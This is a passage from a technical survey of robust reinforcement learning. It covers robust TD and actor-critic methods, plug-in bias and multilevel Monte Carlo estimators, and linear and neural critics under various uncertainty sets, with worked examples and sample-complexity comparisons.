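Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates a value estimate after every observed transition. For R-contamination, the robust version is

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ c + γ(1−R)V(s′) + γR · max V − Q(s,a) ],

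where α is a step size and V(s) is the average of Q(s,·) under the policy. The data supply the cost c and the next state s′, while the maximum comes from the table. One sample is enough because the support function is linear in P₀, so the average of the bracketed target over s′ equals the right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation.

In the earlier two-state example (γ = 0.9, R = 0.1), the all-safe policy has V(g) = 1.355 and V(b) = 2.305. Trying the risky action gives a target of 1.305 if the system stays in g (probability 0.8) and 2.075 if it moves to b (probability 0.2). The average target is 1.459, which is the robust Q-value of the risky action.

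Wang and Zou prove that the estimates converge if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. They state no other condition in their theorem, but the data must also keep covering every state-action pair. For example, the all-safe policy never reaches b under the nominal model. If the table starts at zero and the data come from this policy, the entry for b stays at zero, so g looks like the worst state and V(g) converges to 0.5 instead of 1.355. The critic therefore needs data from states that a good policy avoids, since the adversary may send the system there. An exploratory policy can collect these data, and the update needs no correction for the change of policy because it averages over the evaluated policy's actions at s′.

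Wang and Zou's 2021 paper measures the cost of coverage for robust Q-learning, which replaces the average over actions by a minimum. Up to constants and logarithms, accuracy ε takes

1/(μ_min(1−γ)⁵ε²) + t_mix/(μ_min(1−γ))

transitions. Here μ_min is the long-run frequency of the least visited state-action pair, and t_mix is the time the system takes to forget its starting state. With 20 equally frequent pairs, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the first term is 2 × 10⁸. Ordinary Q-learning has a bound of the same order.

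### Wang and Zou's actor-critic

The actor needs the earlier two-term gradient for R-contamination, Σₛ μ(s)G(s) + γR/(1−γ) · G(w), where G(s) adds up the discounted local effects u along a nominal run from s, and w is the worst state. Wang and Zou estimate it as follows:

1. Draw a random run length T by stopping with probability 1−γ(1−R) at each step.
2. Start from μ, follow the policy for T steps in the nominal simulator, and record u(s_T)/(1−γ(1−R)), using the critic's Q-values.
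3. Restart in the state with the highest estimated value, do the same, and multiply the result by γR/(1−γ).
4. Add the two results and average over M pairs of runs.

The random length replaces discounting, because a run lasts k steps with probability proportional to (γ(1−R))ᵏ. In the two-state example, the first run always ends in g and contributes 0.1039/0.19 = 0.547 to the total slope of 0.945. The second starts in b, ends in g 81% of the time, and contributes the rest on average. The critic can learn from one continuous trajectory, but the actor needs a simulator that it can restart in a chosen state.

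A small critic error can change which state looks worst, which changes the whole second term. Wang and Zou's convergence theorem therefore uses the smoothed objective, in which the restart state has probability proportional to exp(ωV). A critic error of e then biases the gradient by an amount of order ωe. Since ω is of order 1/ε, keeping the bias at order ε requires e to be of order ε², and the critic needs about ε⁻⁴ transitions per policy step to reach that accuracy. Over ε⁻³ policy steps, this comes to about ε⁻⁷ transitions. The theorem assumes a tabular policy, a starting distribution that covers every state, and a critic that reaches the required accuracy for every policy produced during training.

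The published proof does not quite reach the ε⁻⁷ rate. Its final bound contains the square root of the gradient bias, so a bias of order ε guarantees only an error of order √ε. The square root appears because the proof multiplies the bias by the largest possible gradient. The inequality xy ≤ x²/8 + 2y², with x the size of the gradient and y the size of the bias, separates the two factors. The proof can then absorb the gradient term into the progress made at each step, so the bound contains the bias itself and gives the ε⁻⁷ rate.

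The ε⁻⁷ rate comes from the method, though, not from the difficulty of the problem. For policy tables, R-contamination is equivalent to an ordinary MDP with discount γ(1−R). *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* (Kumar, Dahan and colleagues, 2026) gives an actor-critic for ordinary MDPs that needs on the order of ε⁻² samples, improving on the previous best rate of ε⁻³. A policy's robust excess cost is at most 1 + γR/((1−γ) min μ) times its excess cost in the equivalent MDP, so this method would also reach the robust optimum at the ε⁻² rate. With 10 states, uniform starts, γ = 0.9 and R = 0.1, the factor is 10, and the method would need about 100 times as many samples as it needs for the same accuracy in the equivalent MDP.

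In Wang and Zou's experiments, the robust actor-critic had better worst-case performance than an ordinary one on Garnet problems with 30 or 40 states. Most of these tests used small neural networks for both the policy and the critic. They provide little evidence about robustness, for the same reason as Wang and Zou's policy gradient tests on Garnet problems. A comparison on the Taxi task is more informative. The robust actor-critic, which uses its critic to find the worst state, did much better in the worst case than a method that trained a second player to choose where to send the taxi whenever the adversary intervened. However, this was a single task, and Wang and Zou scored both methods with their own robust TD algorithm and a neural network, so errors in that estimate may have affected the comparison.

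### Why other uncertainty sets are harder

For most other sets, the support function is nonlinear in the nominal probabilities, so the plug-in method, which replaces these probabilities with observed frequencies, gives a biased estimate.

Suppose the next state has value 1 with probability q and value 0 otherwise. A chi-square set contains the distributions p with Σ(p−P₀)²/P₀ ≤ β, so the adversary can raise the probability of the bad outcome to

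σ(q) = q + √(βq(1−q)),

or to 1 if this is larger than 1. With q = 0.5 and β = 0.04, the support function is 0.6. Two samples show the bad outcome zero, one or two times with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the plug-in estimates are 0, 0.6 and 1. Their average is 0.55.

| Samples | Average plug-in estimate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.581 | 0.019 |
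| 8 | 0.593 | 0.007 |

With one sample, the observed frequencies contain no uncertainty for the adversary to exploit, so a robust TD update that plugs in a single sample is ordinary TD and learns the nominal values. The same happens with KL sets. A total variation adversary can still put probability on transitions that were not observed, but plugging in one sample turns a ball of radius β into contamination with R = β. In the earlier example with three next states, the average estimate would be 0.75 instead of 0.80.

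For all these sets, the support function is concave in the nominal probabilities, so by Jensen's inequality the plug-in estimate is never too high on average. Plug-in errors therefore make policies look safer than they are. The errors also accumulate through the Bellman equation. A shortfall of b at every update can lower the values by γb/(1−γ), so at γ = 0.9 a shortfall of 0.05 can become 0.45.

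### Multilevel Monte Carlo

Larger batches shrink the bias, roughly in proportion to 1/N for N samples when the support function is smooth. Multilevel Monte Carlo can remove it without a large batch at every update. Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning*, use it for KL sets. Their estimator draws a random level n with probability pₙ = g(1−g)ⁿ, then draws 2ⁿ⁺¹ next states and computes

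Δₙ = σ̂(all samples) − ½ [ σ̂(odd samples) + σ̂(even samples) ],

where σ̂ is the plug-in estimate. The output is V(s′₁) + Δₙ/pₙ, with s′₁ the first sample.

Dividing by pₙ makes up for how rarely level n occurs. The average output is therefore the average one-sample estimate plus the average corrections from one sample to two, from two to four, and so on. In the chi-square example, these terms are 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.031 + 0.012 + …, which add up to the true value, 0.6.

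The parameter g must keep both the expected number of samples and the variance finite. The expected number of samples is Σₙ pₙ2ⁿ⁺¹ = 2g/(2g−1), which is finite only if g exceeds 1/2. The variance depends on Δₙ, in which the linear part of the sampling error cancels because the frequencies in the full sample are the average of those in its two halves. If the support function is smooth, the remaining error is of order 2⁻ⁿ, and the sum over n of its square divided by pₙ is finite only if g is below 3/4. Wang, Si and colleagues use g = 5/8, which takes five samples on average. An earlier version by Liu and coauthors used g below 1/2, so its expected number of samples was infinite. In tests on an inventory problem, the new version needed fewer samples at every level of error.

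These results require a small KL radius. The radius can be at most 0.051 when the smallest positive transition probability, p_min, is 0.1, and at most 0.005 when p_min is 0.01. *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (Wang, Zou and Wang, 2024) removes this restriction by capping the level, which also works for total variation and chi-square sets. The cap leaves a small bias that shrinks exponentially as the cap rises. With g = 1/2, each level up to the cap adds one sample on average. Capping at level 20 would therefore take about 21 samples on average and leave the same bias as a plug-in estimate from two million samples, although a single update would occasionally draw two million.

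Wang, Zou and Wang's Q-learning method needs on the order of |S||A|/((1−γ)⁵ε²) samples for total variation and chi-square sets. For KL sets, the bound has an extra factor of 1/p_min², compared with 1/p_min⁶ in Wang, Si and colleagues' bound. Rare transitions matter because a KL adversary can make them more likely, and the learner cannot account for them if it has never seen them.

Large batches can match the total variation and chi-square rates, by an argument that is not in the paper. The argument uses robust Bellman iteration with a fresh batch of N samples for every state-action pair in each round. The plug-in error is of order 1/((1−γ)√N), and iteration magnifies it by up to 1/(1−γ), so reaching error ε requires N of order 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²). About 1/(1−γ) rounds are enough, up to logarithms, so the total number of samples matches those rates. Multilevel sampling has the advantage that a typical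 update needs few samples, whereas each large batch would have about a million at γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1.

Storing an estimated kernel uses the data more efficiently. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a rate of |S||A|/((1−γ)³ε²) samples for ordinary MDPs and shows that robust learning with total variation sets needs no more. If the radius is well above 1−γ, it needs fewer, by a factor of the radius divided by 1−γ. At γ = 0.99 and radius 0.1, it needs a tenth as many samples.

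### Estimating visits under the worst kernel

Even with accurate robust Q-values, a learner must estimate how often the policy visits each state under the worst kernel. There are several ways to do this, and each needs different coverage.

Restarting the simulator works when the adversary's changes are equivalent to jumps to known states, as in Wang and Zou's actor. For total variation balls, the rank-one formula from the earlier section requires extra runs of the nominal model from the highest- and lowest-value states, so the simulator must be able to start in either one.

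Importance weighting needs no restarts. It weights each nominal run by the ratio of its probability under the worst kernel to its probability under P₀. This works only if P₀ allows every transition the adversary might use, which holds for KL and chi-square sets but not for contamination or total variation sets. The weights also vary widely on long runs. In the KL example with three next states, the average squared weight is 1.12 for one step, but about 300 for 50 such steps and 90,000 for 100. If the simulator can repeat a step, there is no need to multiply weights. For a KL set, it can draw s′ from P₀, accept it with probability exp((V(s′) − max V)/λ), and otherwise draw again. The accepted states follow the worst distribution exactly if V and λ are exact, and the example takes two draws per step on average.

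A third option is to estimate the nominal kernel, solve for the worst kernel and simulate it. The data must cover every state-action pair that matters under the worst kernel, including pairs that are rare under P₀. The estimated kernel also takes |S| times as much memory as a Q-table.

For sa-rectangular sets, the actor can avoid estimating visits altogether by using mirror descent, which needs only the robust Q-values of every action.

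### Finite-sample rates

Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025), in *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, take this route for long-run average cost. They assume a generative model, meaning a simulator that returns a next state for any requested state and action. Their critic estimates the average cost g and the relative values V, using multilevel sampling for total variation and Wasserstein sets, and then computes

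Q(s,a) = c(s,a) − g + σₛₐ(V).

Without a discount factor, the Bellman update no longer shrinks every error. Values that are all off by the same constant, for example, still satisfy the Bellman equation. Xu and colleagues therefore measure errors in a way that ignores constants, and prove that the update shrinks the remaining error by the same factor for every policy, which matters because the actor keeps changing the policy. The proof assumes that under P₀ every policy can eventually take the system from any state to any other without getting locked into a cycle, and that the uncertainty set is small enough to preserve this.

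The actor takes a number of mirror steps proportional to log(1/ε), with growing step sizes. Each step multiplies the excess cost by 1−1/M and adds a critic error, where M is the largest mismatch between how often the optimal policy and the current policy visit a state. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the method needs on the order of |S||A|/ε² samples for contamination sets and (|S||A|)²/ε² for total variation and Wasserstein sets. The extra factor of |S||A| arises because the multilevel estimates must be controlled for all state-action pairs at once. The 2026 counterexample does not affect these results, because the uncertainty sets are sa-rectangular and the critic computes the robust Q-value of every action.

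The constants can still be large. Critic errors of size ε can build up to a multiple of Mε over the actor's steps, so the critic has to be about M times as accurate as the final policy. This multiplies its samples by M², and the number of actor steps also grows with M. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) makes a similar cost explicit for ordinary MDPs. Its bound is

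(|S|t_mix³ + |S||A|t_mix²) χ³/ε²,

up to logarithms, where the number of policy steps is proportional to the constant χ. Doubling χ therefore multiplies the bound by eight.

Constraints make the stated rates worse. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) reports ε⁻⁴ samples if some policy meets the constraints with slack, and ε⁻⁶ otherwise. The earlier hardness result for constrained problems also applies to average costs, again through restarts. With many constraints, the constants in such rates therefore cannot all be polynomial in the problem size unless NP-hard problems have efficient randomised algorithms.

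| Actor-critic method | Cost and uncertainty set | Stated samples, in ε |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zou | Discounted, contamination | ε⁻⁷ |
| Xu and colleagues | Average, contamination, total variation or Wasserstein | ε⁻² |
| *Primal-Only Actor Critic* | Average with constraints, robust | ε⁻⁴ with slack, ε⁻⁶ without |
| Kumar, Dahan and colleagues | Discounted, not robust | ε⁻² |
| *Sharp Convergence* | Average, not robust | ε⁻² |

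Robust and ordinary actor-critic methods thus have the same dependence on ε in the unconstrained average-cost case, but only with a generative model. Xu and colleagues note that for their Q-learning method to learn at the same rate from a single trajectory, one would also have to prove that the data cover every state-action pair and that the dependence between successive samples does not worsen the rate.

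## Approximating the worst-case value function

When a problem has too many states for a value table, the critic has to estimate values with a formula that has far fewer numbers. The simplest choice is linear. Each state has a short list of features ψ₁(s), …, ψ_d(s), such as position, speed and battery charge, and the critic estimates

V_w(s) = w₁ψ₁(s) + … + w_dψ_d(s).

With 20 features, the critic stores 20 weights however many states there are.

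The Bellman equation usually has no solution of this form, because one Bellman update can turn a weighted sum of features into a function that is not one. The critic instead looks for weights that solve the projected Bellman equation,

V_w = Π T V_w.

Here T is the Bellman operator, which replaces a value function by the expected cost of one step plus γ times the next value. The projection Π then finds the weighted sum of features closest to the result. It measures distance in the norm

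‖V‖_ν² = Σₛ ν(s) V(s)²,

where ν(s) is the long-run fraction of time that the sampled trajectory spends in s. Errors in states that the trajectory rarely visits therefore count for little.

### One norm for ordinary TD, two for robust TD

Ordinary TD learning with linear features updates the weights after each transition by

w ← w + α ψ(s) [ c + γV_w(s′) − V_w(s) ].

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in the 1990s that this converges if the samples come from the policy being evaluated. Let D be the difference between two value functions. The Bellman operator T replaces D(s) with γ times the average of D over next states. By Jensen's inequality, the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. If s is drawn from the stationary distribution ν, the next state s′ also has distribution ν, so the average of D(s′)² is ‖D‖_ν². T therefore multiplies the ν-norm of D by at most γ. The projection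 Π does not increase this norm, so ΠT is a γ-contraction and has exactly one fixed point.

The robust Bellman operator is also a γ-contraction, but in the maximum norm, which measures the largest difference between two value functions in any state. Projection can increase that difference, and the robust operator can increase the distance between the two functions in the ν-norm.

A problem with two states, A and B, shows both effects. All costs are zero, so the true robust value is zero everywhere. The nominal model always leads to A, and a contamination adversary with R = 0.1 may send the system to B. The critic has one feature, equal to 1 in A and 3 in B, and γ is 0.9. Starting from w = 1, the estimated values are 1 and 3. The robust Bellman update gives 0.9 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3) = 1.08 in both states, so the largest error falls from 3 to 1.08. But all the samples come from A, so the projection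 fits only the value in A. It sets w = 1.08, which raises the estimate for B to 3.24. The weight grows by 8% every round without bound, although w = 0 would represent the true values exactly. If the nominal model leads to B one time in a hundred, the weight still grows by 3.5% a round.

### A limit on the adversary

Tamar, Mannor and Xu proposed a condition in 2014 that rules out such divergence. As Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Actor-Critic for Robust Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, restate it, there must be a β below 1 such that

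γ p(s′|s,a) ≤ β P₀(s′|s,a)

for every kernel p in the uncertainty set and every transition. The adversary may then make a transition more likely by a factor of at most β/γ.

This condition is enough because the support functions of two value functions V and W differ by at most the largest expectation of |V − W| under any kernel in the set. By the condition, γ times that expectation is at most β times the expectation of |V − W| under the nominal model P₀. P₀ also generates the samples, so the argument for ordinary TD applies with β in place of γ, and the projected robust operator is a β-contraction in the ν-norm.

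The same contraction bounds the error that remains after unlimited training. Let V be the robust value function of the policy. Since V = TV, the critic's error V_w − V is the sum of ΠTV_w − ΠTV and ΠV − V. The first part is at most β times the error itself, so

‖V_w − V‖_ν ≤ ‖ΠV − V‖_ν / (1−β).

The numerator is the error of the best possible weights. At β = 0.95, the critic may be 20 times worse than that.

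The condition is very strict in practice. At γ = 0.9, no transition may become more than 1.11 times as likely as under the nominal model, and at γ = 0.99 the limit is 1.01 times. Under contamination with R = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, every state would need a nominal probability of at least 0.47 of being the next state, which is impossible with more than two states. If the adversary can reach a state that the nominal model never reaches, as in the example with A and B, the right-hand side is zero for that transition while the left-hand side is positive, so no β satisfies the condition, however small the uncertainty set.

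KL and chi-square adversaries can also violate the condition by making rare transitions much more likely. Doubling a transition probability of 0.01 requires a KL radius of only 0.004. KL and chi-square are both f-divergences, and Zhou and colleagues prove that for every f-divergence and every positive radius, some well-behaved nominal model violates the condition.

However, a violation does not prove that the critic diverges. For chi-square sets, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a weaker requirement, though this argument is not in Zhou and colleagues' paper. A radius of ρ means that Σ p(s′)²/P₀(s′) is at most 1+ρ, so the expectation of |V − W| under p is at most √(1+ρ) times its root mean square under P₀. The projected operator is then a contraction whenever γ√(1+ρ) is below 1, which at γ = 0.9 allows any radius up to 0.23. With ρ = 0.04, the adversary can roughly triple a transition probability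 of 0.01, and the contraction factor is still 0.92.

Another option is to minimise ‖ΠTV_w − V_w‖_ν² directly instead of relying on the contraction. In the example with A and B, this quantity is 0.0064w² for positive w, so descent leads to zero. Wang and Zou (2021) give a robust version of TDC, a TD method with a gradient correction, and prove that it converges to a stationary point without any extra condition on γ. But the support function makes the objective non-convex in general, and the stationary point may be far from the best weights.

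### Values at states that nobody sampled

Even when the critic is stable, its update targets are hard to compute, because a sampled transition contains only one next state and the adversary's response depends on the values of the other possible next states. With a KL set, the critic would need the dual variable λ for every state-action pair, which it cannot store when there are too many pairs for a table. With an L2 ball, it needs the average value over the possible next states. With a Wasserstein set, which limits how far the adversary can move probability, it has to search for the worst state near each sampled one.

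The contamination model requires the maximum of V_w over the whole state space. If the critic searches only the states it has visited, it may miss the worst one and make the policy look too safe. Searching every state tends to select one whose value the critic overestimates. For example, if a million states have the same true value and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will be about 0.49 too high. The Bellman equation then carries this error into the value of every other state. The maximum can also be hard to find when the features are complicated functions of a continuous state.

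Zhou and colleagues respond by choosing uncertainty sets whose support functions a critic can estimate from nominal samples.

### Double sampling

In a double-sampling set, the simulator draws m possible next states from the nominal model, and the adversary decides which of them becomes the real one. Without an adversary, each would have probability 1/m. The adversary may change these probabilities within a given radius δ. With m = 2, the support function is

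σ(V) = E[ ½(V(s′₁) + V(s′₂)) + δ|V(s′₁) − V(s′₂)| ].

The expression inside the brackets is an unbiased estimate that needs only two samples. In the earlier example with next-state values (0, 1, 3) and nominal probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the average gap between two samples is 0.78. At δ = 1/6, the support function is therefore 0.5 + 0.13 = 0.63.

Double sampling makes the bias that multilevel sampling was designed to remove part of the uncertainty set's definition. In the earlier chi-square example, plugging two samples into the formula gave 0.55 on average instead of 0.6. For the double-sampling set with m = 2 and δ = 0.1, 0.55 is the exact value of the support function. The drawback is that the designer no longer chooses the set of kernels directly, because it follows from m, δ and the nominal model. If the nominal model is deterministic, both samples are the same state and the adversary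 has no effect.

For small δ, double-sampling sets satisfy Tamar, Mannor and Xu's condition. If a state has nominal probability q, exactly one of the two samples lands there with probability 2q(1−q), and the adversary can then choose it with probability at most ½ + δ. Adding the probability q² that both land there gives a total of at most (1+2δ)q. The condition therefore holds if

δ < (1−γ)/(2γ),

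which is 0.056 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99. Zhou and colleagues use δ = 1/6 and γ = 0.99 in their neural-network experiments, so this guarantee does not cover them.

Zhou and colleagues also claim that linear features can represent the robust Q-values exactly if the nominal model is a linear MDP, in which costs and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features φ(s,a). Their proof averages over all but one of the sampled next states and wrongly treats the result as a function of the remaining state alone, when it also depends on s and a. For example, suppose the next state has value 1 with probability x and value 0 otherwise, where x and 1−x are the two features. Two samples differ with probability 2x(1−x), so the support function is x + 2δx(1−x), which is not linear in the features. Adding the products of all pairs of features would make the representation exact for m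 = 2, but a critic with 100 features would then need about 5,000.

### From an adversary to a penalty on the weights

Zhou and colleagues' other proposal measures the distance between distributions by an integral probability metric, or IPM. This is the largest difference between the expectations that two distributions assign to any function in a chosen class. They choose the class of functions that the critic itself can represent with weights of length at most 1:

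d(p, P₀) = max over ‖ξ‖ ≤ 1 of Σₛ′ (p(s′) − P₀(s′)) ψ(s′)·ξ.

The uncertainty set contains every p within distance δ of P₀. One feature, say the first, equals 1 in every state, so the critic can raise or lower all values together.

Let y be the difference between the expected feature vectors of the next state under p and under P₀. By the definition above, d(p, P₀) is the length of y. The first entry of y is zero, because the constant feature has expectation 1 under both distributions. Moving from P₀ to p changes the expected value of V_w by y·w. The adversary therefore wants y to point in the direction of w̃, the weight vector without its first entry, and to be as long as the set allows. This adds δ‖w̃‖, so

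σ(V_w) = Σₛ′ P₀(s′)V_w(s′) + δ‖w̃‖.

The TD target becomes c + γV_w(s′) + γδ‖w̃‖. Computing it requires one nominal sample and no search over states, and it also works for deterministic simulators. Large weights make the estimated value sensitive to small changes in the features, and this adversary exploits that sensitivity.

We can check the formula on the earlier two-state example with a good state g and a bad state b. If the second feature is 1 in b and 0 in g, its weight is V(b) − V(g), and the penalty is δ times that difference. This matches the support function of a total variation ball of radius δ, since the adversary can move at most δ of probability from g to b.

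The derivation assumes that the adversary can produce every y of length δ, but some of these may require negative probabilities. Zhou and colleagues note that the formula is exact if every next state has positive nominal probability and δ is small. In a large state space most transitions have probability zero, and the penalty is then only an upper bound on what an adversary limited to valid probabilities could add.

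Convergence requires a small δ here too. Between two weight vectors, the penalties differ by at most δ times the distance between the vectors. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix Σₛ ν(s)ψ(s)ψ(s)ᵀ, which measures how well the samples distinguish the features. A distance of 1 between weight vectors produces a difference of at least √λ between the value functions in the ν-norm. The projected operator is therefore a contraction if

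δ < √λ (1−γ)/γ.

Zhou and colleagues state the condition with λ instead of √λ. This is stricter than necessary, because λ is at most 1 when one feature is constant. In the two-state example, a policy that always takes the risky action spends a sixth of its time in b, which gives λ = 0.135. At γ = 0.9, δ can be up to 0.041 under the condition with √λ, but only 0.015 under the published one. A policy that always takes the safe action never visits b, so λ is zero and no positive δ is allowed.

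If the operator is a contraction and the influence of the starting state decays geometrically, robust linear TD converges for both kinds of uncertainty set when the step size at update k is proportional to 1/k. After K updates, the expected squared distance from the limiting weights is of order 1/K, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the distance therefore takes about four times as many updates, as in ordinary TD.

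### Too few features can hide the adversary

The value function given by the limiting weights may still be far from the true one, V. Zhou and colleagues bound the remaining error by ‖ΠV − V‖_ν/(1−β), as under Tamar, Mannor and Xu's condition. That bound requires T to contract the difference between V_w and V even if V is not a weighted sum of features, but the contraction argument for IPM sets covers only such sums.

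The gap matters in the two-state example if the critic's only feature is the constant one. All distributions then have the same expected features, so the uncertainty set contains every possible kernel. The worst kernel sends the system to b at every step, which gives the all-safe policy a robust value of 9.05 in g. But w̃ is empty and the penalty is zero, so the critic learns the nominal value, 0.5. The samples only visit g, where a constant can match the robust value exactly. The published error bound is therefore zero, while the actual error is 8.55.

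A bound in the maximum norm avoids the problem, provided the penalty formula is exact. Suppose some weighted sum of features, V_u, is within e of the robust value function in every state. One robust Bellman update brings it within γe, so it changes V_u by at most (1+γ)e. By the contraction on weighted sums, V_w is then within (1+γ)e/(1−β) of V_u in the ν-norm, and the critic's total error is at most

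e + (1+γ)e/(1−β).

In the example, e is 0.475 and β is 0.9, so the bound is 9.5. This is loose, but it does not certify a wrong answer. The bound also shows that the features must fit the values in states that the nominal trajectory never visits.

### Transition models that stay linear

Projection would be unnecessary if every Bellman update stayed within the span of the features. R-rectangular sets have this property, because the adversary chooses each of the r factors separately and the mixture weights φᵢ(s,a) are known:

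Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + γ Σᵢ φᵢ(s,a) σᵢ(V),

where σᵢ(V) is the largest expected value that factor i can produce. Apart from the known cost, the robust Q-function is linear in φ, and its only unknowns are the r numbers σ₁, …, σ_r. Kitamura and colleagues compare the structure to that of low-rank MDPs, in which the transition kernel has a similar decomposition.

We can find these numbers by starting with any guess, computing V from the formula, solving the r maximisation problems to get a new guess, and repeating. Like robust Bellman iteration on a table, this update is a γ-contraction in the maximum norm, and it involves no projection that could break the contraction. With 20 factors, each update solves 20 maximisation problems, compared with 10,000 for an sa-rectangular set with 1,000 states and 10 actions.

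This exactness depends on strong assumptions. The mixture weights must be known and correct, so that only the factors are uncertain. If friction changes which factor a robot's movement resembles, for instance, the true dynamics may lie outside the uncertainty set. The learner also needs samples from each factor, and estimating σᵢ from them introduces the same plug-in bias as before.

Some adversaries that choose separately for each state and action also preserve linearity. For example, contaminating a linear nominal model adds the same constant, γR max V, to every Q-value, and the mixture weights can represent it because they sum to one. However, the critic still has to compute max V.

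### Simulating the adversary

Another approach is to collect the samples from the adversary's kernel instead of the nominal one. In the example with A and B, suppose the simulator sends the system to B with probability 0.1. The projection now has to fit both states, and each round multiplies the weight by 0.72 instead of 1.08, so the same critic converges with the same feature.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, build a method on this principle. They assume that the designer has K simulators, such as an inventory model with low, normal or peak demand. In each state, the adversary chooses the probabilities with which the next transition comes from each simulator. The same probabilities apply to all actions, so the set is s-rectangular. The policy is fixed during evaluation, and each round has three steps:

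1. Simulate the policy against the current adversary. In every state, draw an action from the policy and a simulator k from the adversary's probabilities, then let simulator k produce the next state.
2. Use ordinary TD with linear features to estimate Q(s,a,k), the expected cost if the adversary uses simulator k for this step and then returns to its current strategy.
3. Average Q(s,a,k) over the policy's actions to get H(s,k), and shift the adversary's probabilities towards simulators with a higher H.

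If the adversary may choose any probabilities, the third step sets them in proportion to exp(Σᵢ αᵢHᵢ(s,k)/λ), where Hᵢ is the estimate from round i and αᵢ = √i gives later rounds more weight. The method computes these probabilities only when the simulation reaches s. Since the critic is linear, the method can store one running sum of weight vectors instead of a table over states. The final value estimate is a weighted average over all rounds.

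Each TD run can be short because the random errors of the runs largely cancel in the average over rounds. A run only needs enough steps to remove its bias, and this takes on the order of log²(1/ε) steps. The number of rounds is of order 1/ε², so the total number of samples is also of order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. No method can improve on this dependence on ε, because ordinary MDPs already require it.

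Li and colleagues need no limit on the discount factor or on how much the simulators differ. But they assume that under every policy and adversary the system approaches its long-run distribution at a geometric rate, and that the features remain linearly independent on the states it visits. Their proof also has a gap. It establishes the main concentration bound for one fixed state at a time, but the theorem applies that bound to all states at once. Closing the gap in a continuous state space requires a covering argument, which should be possible but would add a factor that depends on the number of features.

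The remaining error depends on ε_approx, the largest error of the linear TD solution across all states, policies and adversaries. The theorem covers only target accuracies above 8ε_approx/(1−γ), which is 80ε_approx at γ = 0.9.

To improve the policy, Li and colleagues solve a small zero-sum game between actions and simulators in each state that the simulation visits, then evaluate the resulting policy and repeat. This accounts for the adversary's response to a new mix of actions, which plain mirror descent ignored in the V-shaped example. It also makes the guarantee much weaker, because the target accuracy ε must now be at least 128D²ε_approx/(1−γ)³, where D ≥ 1 is the mismatch between visits and starting probabilities. Even with D = 1 and γ = 0.9, this is 128,000 times ε_approx. Since no cost exceeds 10, the guarantee is trivial unless the linear values are accurate to within 0.0001 everywhere.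 The number of samples still grows as 1/ε², but each evaluation must be accurate to within (1−γ)²ε/(16D²). At γ = 0.9, this multiplies the samples per evaluation by at least 2.56 million, a factor that the stated bound omits.

Choosing simulators can be easier than choosing a KL radius. Li and colleagues point out that the same error in a Poisson demand rate can correspond to very different radii. A change from 1 to 2 customers a day has a KL divergence of 0.39, while a change from 100 to 101 has one of 0.005. But a policy that is robust to simulators with demand rates of 5 and 15 has no guarantee at a rate of 10 unless the designer adds a simulator for it, because mixing the two doesn't reproduce that demand. An equal mixture has the same mean as a rate of 10, but its variance is 35 instead of 10.

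### Neural critics and three kinds of error

A neural critic learns its features together with its weights. Zhou and colleagues extend the IPM penalty to neural critics by applying it to all the network's parameters except the last layer's bias. The derivation supports only the penalty on the last layer's weights, which corresponds to an adversary if the earlier layers are frozen and their outputs are fixed features. During training, however, the features change and the uncertainty set changes with them. The penalty also depends on the features' scale, since multiplying a feature by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 cuts that weight's contribution to the penalty tenfold without changing the estimated values. Penalising the earlier layers discourages this rescaling, but no known uncertainty set corresponds to the combined penalty.

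Later work on constrained problems has reused this critic. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) applies the same penalty to a neural value function and then fits the robust Q-function by linear regression. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) uses Zhou and colleagues' robust TD to evaluate policies under IPM sets. The limits on what the penalty represents apply to both methods.

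For any critic, we can split the difference between its estimate and the worst case that the designer cares about into three parts:

estimate − true worst case = (estimate − V_w) + (V_w − V) + (V − true worst case).

Here V_w is what the critic would learn from unlimited data, and V is the exact robust value for the chosen uncertainty set. More samples reduce the first part, the sampling error, and better features reduce the second, the approximation error. The third part comes from the uncertainty set, so if the set is fixed, more data or a larger network won't reduce it. With IPM sets, adding a feature changes both the second and third parts, because the features also define the set.

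A larger network usually lowers the approximation error but needs more data. *Robust Actor-Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (2026) balances the two for a neural critic, assuming that Bellman updates produce functions with bounded slopes. With n samples and d-dimensional inputs, the squared approximation and sampling errors are both of order n^(−2/(d+2)), up to logarithmic factors. Halving the critic's error then takes 16 times as much data for two-dimensional inputs and about 4,000 times as much for ten-dimensional ones. A linear critic needs only four times as much data to halve its sampling error, but more data does not reduce its approximation error.

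| Critic | Main condition | Sampling error | Error left with unlimited data | Limits of the uncertainty set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double sampling, m = 2 | δ below (1−γ)/(2γ) | 1/√K after K updates | Best fit in the ν-norm, divided by 1−β | Only reweights transitions of the nominal model |
| IPM with linear features | δ below √λ(1−γ)/γ | 1/√K after K updates | A multiple of the best fit in the maximum norm | Depends on the choice and scale of the features |
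| R-rectangular model | Known, correct mixture weights | Depends on the factor sets | None | Cannot change how factors combine |
| Mixture of simulators, Li and colleagues | Geometric mixing under every adversary | 1/√n after n samples | Up to 8ε_approx/(1−γ) | Covers only mixtures of the listed simulators |

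## Neural-network policies and adversaries in theory and in tests

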